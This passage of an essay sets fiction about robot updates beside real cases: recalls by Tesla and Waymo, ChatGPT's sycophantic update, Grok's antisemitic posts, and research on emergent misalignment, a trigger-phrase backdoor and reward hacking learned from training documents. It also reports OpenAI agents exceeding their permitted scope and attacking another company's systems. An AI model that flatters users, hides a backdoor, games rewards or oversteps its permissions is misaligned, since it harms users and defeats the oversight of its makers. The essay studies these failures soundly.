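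Two more changes to the story would test for fears that surveys have mostly missed. To test fear of a safety rule applied too far, the robot could tell the father in some versions that the street is dangerous and that it is holding him for his own good. If this makes readers more uneasy, they fear the protection itself. To test unease about servants and masters, an earlier scene could show the family either thanking the robot or shutting it in a cupboard every night. Readers who fear a deserved revenge should find the freed robot more frightening if the family had shut it away, but they may also feel sorrier for it, so the researcher would need to ask about both fear and sympathy.

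To test the view that the plot is only a storytelling device, researchers could ask readers how gripping the story was and then, in what looks like a separate survey, how much they worry about updates to things they own. If every version is gripping but leaves people no more worried than the routine update does, the sceptic has a good case. Asking the same readers again two weeks later, as Appel and colleagues did, would show whether any worry lasts.

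## Whether remote updates change the priorities of real machines

Companies now remotely update cars and chatbots that people already use, and some updates have made them less safe. The evidence is most detailed for cars because in the United States manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports with dates and software versions.

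### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to a limited group of drivers who were testing Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, software that drives the car while a person supervises. The update introduced a "rolling stop" feature. At a junction where every road has a stop sign, a car could now go through at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping.

Tesla described the feature to the regulator fifteen months later, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). It worked only if the driver had switched it on, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop.

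After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars. The recall was another update that disabled the feature, so nobody had to take a car to a garage. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. NHTSA (2022) said that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash.

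NHTSA has the better argument, even without a crash to cite. A full stop protects a cyclist the cameras have missed, but Tesla had replaced it with a rolling stop that was safe only if the software had detected everyone.

This is a real but mild case of a company weakening a safety rule by remote update. The drivers, but not the pedestrians, had chosen the weaker rule, much as Therese in *Real Humans* wanted Rick's constraints switched off.

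### The investigations of 2025 and 2026

NHTSA has since opened larger investigations into FSD, but it has not established that an update caused the problems. In October 2025 it began investigating cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. In some of the red-light cases, the car seems to have stopped properly and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

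By December NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked which version of FSD each car was running at the time and what Tesla had changed since. It needs those details because two cars of the same model may behave differently if only one has had a particular update, and because Tesla can change the software during the investigation.

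Tesla has also given drivers a more aggressive setting, called "Mad Max". *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that NHTSA contacted the company about it in October 2025. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* cites reports of cars going at least 15 miles per hour over the limit and missing stop signs. The article argues that Tesla's cameras can read such signs, so FSD must be choosing to break the law. That doesn't follow, since a system that can usually read a stop sign may still miss one. The first view, that people fear a machine that chooses for itself, rests on the same inference, but a bystander couldn't tell such a choice from a fault in perception here.

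The other main investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and sent existing cars an update that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view was too poor. NHTSA has found nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which that detection may have failed. In the crashes it reviewed, the driver got no warning until immediately before impact, if at all, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

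Tesla started work on a better version on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. So a late update can also be dangerous, a risk the fictional plot leaves out.

NHTSA upgraded this investigation in March 2026 and was still asking for information in July. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek. One question in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is about the word "regressions", which Tesla uses often in its internal documents. Engineers generally use the word for something that worked until a change broke it, so Tesla's answer may show how it checks whether an update has made its cars worse.

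NHTSA is also considering a petition, opened on 9 October 2026, about Tesla's roughly 1,000 robotaxis. The petitioner alleges that the cars exceed speed limits in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### Waymo and the school buses

The closest real match to the plot involves Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers there must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

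Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It worked like this:

1. The software already had features to keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses.
2. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or of another priority vehicle.
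4. The car then moved off to get out of the way.

The release affected 3,067 vehicles. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault, and nobody was hit. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. The company told NHTSA that the corrected software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles over appropriately remaining stationary".

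The update changed how the software assessed the road, and the failure came from applying the existing rules to that new assessment. The features for courtesy to buses were there before the update, and no engineer raised their priority above the safety of children. The robots that sit still in "Little Lost Robot" go wrong in a similar way, since their beliefs change while their First Law stays the same.

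The correction did not end the incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19, and that its lawyer complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about software updates. Some of those five cars may not have had the correction yet, since Waymo did not finish updating all its cars until 17 November.

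That can't explain what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

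The car was right to stop, but it started moving again because a remote employee or contractor, who was doing a routine job and meant no harm, gave it a wrong answer. This supports the second view's point about obedience, that a machine which accepts outside instructions is only as safe as the person giving them.

Waymo recalled its software again in July 2026, this time in 3,871 vehicles. In April, six cars had driven past ramp closure signs into motorway roadworks in Phoenix. In May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May cases to software that failed to recognise the roadworks or "inappropriately" gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. In the latter case, avoiding one danger took the car into another, which is a small version of the third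 view's problem of a safety rule applied too far. The filing does not trace this fault to any particular update, although Waymo again used an update to correct it.

### Chatbots that changed for everyone at once

A chatbot usually runs on its maker's computers, so the maker can change it for every user without sending anything to their devices. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later and restored an earlier version.

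The company had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings during training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). To see how that can happen, it helps to compare this kind of training with Asimov's strict ranking. Trainers commonly score each answer on several measures and add the scores together, with a weight on each:

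R = w₁q + w₂u

Here q is how good the answer is by the trainers' standards, u is how much users like it, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. As an invented example, suppose a frank answer has q = 0.9 and u = 0.5, while a flattering one has q = 0.5 and u = 0.9. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, the frank answer wins by 0.9 to 0.5. If the trainers then raise w₂ to 1.5 and leave w₁ alone, the flattering answer wins by 1.85 to 1.65. The old standard has the same weight as before, but it no longer decides the outcome. OpenAI similarly said that the new feedback signal had weakened the main one, which had been holding flattery in check.

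OpenAI's own tests had not caught this. A small user trial went well, and the company released the model even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compares OpenAI's explanation to an engineer's report after a system failure, except that the fault was in the model's personality. He also notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already had five major updates, so users had been through this sort of change several times, presumably often without noticing.

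On 6 July 2025, Musk's company xAI added a line to the published instructions for Grok, its chatbot that publicly answers people on the social network X. The line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line the same day and temporarily stopped Grok from posting text replies.

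In its apology on 12 July, xAI instead blamed an update late on 7 July that had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. The instructions included not being afraid of offending people and matching the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, so it could answer an extremist post with an extremist reply. They were active for about 16 hours before xAI removed them. The underlying model had not changed. In the terms used for the stories, this is an update that commands, and as with the NS-5s in *I, Robot*, the behaviour stopped once the instructions were gone.

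Although neither chatbot could physically touch anyone, GPT-4o's flattery could still put a person at risk, and OpenAI itself mentioned concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. Grok's posts harmed people by publicly insulting them and threatening to exclude them.

### When narrow training spreads

OpenAI and xAI could both roughly identify the change that caused the trouble. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a change can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it.

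Researchers further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a computer program and gets code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for or what it thought of people and machines. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers, it said that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. On a broader set of questions the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent.

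To find out why, the researchers repeated the training but changed the users' requests to say that the insecure code was for a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the hostile answers almost disappeared. So the code alone does not explain the result. It mattered that the model had learned to give people harmful code without their knowledge. Training on this one kind of betrayal plausibly made the model act more generally like someone who betrays people.

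In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, it gave hostile answers less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With it, the rate on the eight questions rose to about half. Anyone who tested the model without knowing the phrase would have thought it was safe, much as owners of Labors in *Patlabor* had no reason to worry until wind triggered the malfunction.

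The 20 per cent figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the effect, and the model often gave ordinary answers to the same questions. The model was also answering questions, not operating machinery, and other models showed the effect less strongly. In later work from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo most of the damage, at least in the models they studied.

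In fiction, the person who sends the update almost always wants what follows, or at least knows what the update does. Niska means to wake the synths, and the agents in *Gog* mean to kill. A company that made Betley and colleagues' mistake would have intended something much smaller, or nothing harmful. An unintended change may be harder to guard against, because checking the sender's identity and motives would reveal nothing suspicious. It is also hard to say whether such a change frees the machine or commands it. Nobody ordered the hostile answers that the training produced, and there is no sign that the model was inclined to give them before, whereas Ariadne in *Day Zero* seems to have wanted to kill the Reinharts all along.

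### Whether stories of hostile machines affect real ones

Language models learn from text that includes science fiction and articles about machines that turn on people. Some researchers suspect that a model can learn from this text how an artificial intelligence is supposed to behave. If so, these stories might make models more likely to turn on people.

Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers added machine-written documents about artificial intelligence that misbehaves to the training text of some models, and documents about AI that behaves well to the training text of others. They then asked each model what it would do in various situations.

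Extra documents about bad behaviour led to more bad choices, while extra documents about good behaviour cut the rate of bad choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. The differences shrank but did not vanish after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, suggests the same thing. Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude cheats to get a high score in training. Models trained on documents saying that it does became somewhat more likely to cheat, although the documents contained no demonstrations. Standard training afterwards removed the most serious cheating.

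This is decent evidence that text about artificial intelligence can influence how a model behaves, but poor evidence that *I, Robot* has made any machine dangerous. The models in Tice and colleagues' study were far smaller than leading commercial ones. The researchers added artificial documents in bulk, while a novel is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data. A model's choices on a questionnaire may also differ from what it does with real tools. If good examples work as well as they seem to, a developer worried about *The Terminator* could add more stories like Pounce's without removing anything.

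Researchers can train a model from scratch on text they choose, so the effect of stories is easier to measure in models than in audiences who already know the plots.

### Intruders and the law

Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws in commercial robots that could let a stranger take control. *Hacking Robots* (Schneier, 2017) notes a demonstration in which researchers took over robots' cameras, speakers and movements. Others have since reported flaws in newer models, including walking robots.

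Intruders have occasionally got into people's homes this way. In October 2024 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that strangers had taken over robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese company Ecovacs in several American cities that May and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. One of the robots also chased its owner's dog. These attacks are the closest recorded case to the gangsters' plan in *Sunny*, though the robots were much weaker than the one in the story.

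In the European Union a new Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to guard against this. It is due to apply from 20 January 2027, a correction of the date in the original text, which was 14 January. Among other things, a manufacturer will have to:

- design the machine so that connecting another device to it, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard
- protect software that safety depends on against accidental and deliberate corruption
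- make the machine able to identify the safety software installed on it, and collect evidence when anyone changes that software
- keep a log of the versions of safety software loaded after the machine goes on sale, for five years after each one

Machines whose behaviour changes as they learn must also stay within the task and space their maker defined, and people must be able to correct them at any time. A business that alters a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for new protective measures. Private users who alter their own machines for their own use do not take on these duties, so someone like Rain in *Alien: Romulus* would probably be exempt.

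The regulation would not have covered Tesla or Waymo, because road vehicles have their own rules. It also leaves out some household appliances that other European safety laws cover, so the maker of a household robot would first have to work out which law applied.

Investigators can use a log to find out which update a robot was running when it hurt somebody, and protection against corruption can keep intruders out. Neither stops the manufacturer from sending a bad update. The manufacturer still has a general duty to keep its products safe, but somebody has to notice when an update violates it. OpenAI's testers partly noticed a problem with an update, but the company still released it.

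### Which parts of the plot have happened

Several parts of the plot have real counterparts. Companies keep permanent links to machines that people rely on, and they have used those links to send changes that gave safety less weight. Waymo's passengers and ChatGPT's users had no say in the changes and no easy way to detect them. A single update can also reach more people than VIKI did.

In the best-documented cases, the manufacturer sent the update, either by mistake or because it thought the change was an improvement. These cases fit the second view if people fear a careless controller as much as a wicked one, though most of the stories feature a wicked one.

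Updates that free a machine have no clear real-world counterpart, since no company has lifted a robot's safety rule and left the robot to decide for itself what to do. The first view gets more support from a case reported in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates artificial intelligence. During a test, OpenAI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) went far beyond their permitted scope and attacked another company's systems. No outsider had altered the agents, so cutting off remote updates would not have prevented the attack.

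Household robots have never turned violent in large numbers, after an update or for any other reason, and no central machine with a plan of its own has seized a fleet of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because most household robots today are vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which are not capable of holding a family indoors. No robot on sale has anything like the First Law. Makers rely on many separate safeguards, such as speed limits and emergency stops, and an update can weaken one without affecting the others. According to Waymo, its cars' systems for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions were still working when the cars drove past school buses.

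The stories and the real cases differ most in the remedy. In *I, Robot* and *Gog*, the heroes save people by destroying the source of the signal. Tesla, Waymo, OpenAI and xAI all fixed the problem through the same channel that had caused it, or a very similar one, so a customer who had cut the link after the bad update would have missed the fix. The speed of the repair depended largely on whether the company agreed that something was wrong. xAI removed Grok's instructions within a day and OpenAI began to withdraw its update after three days, but Tesla, which had added the rolling stop on purpose, left it in place for fifteen months.
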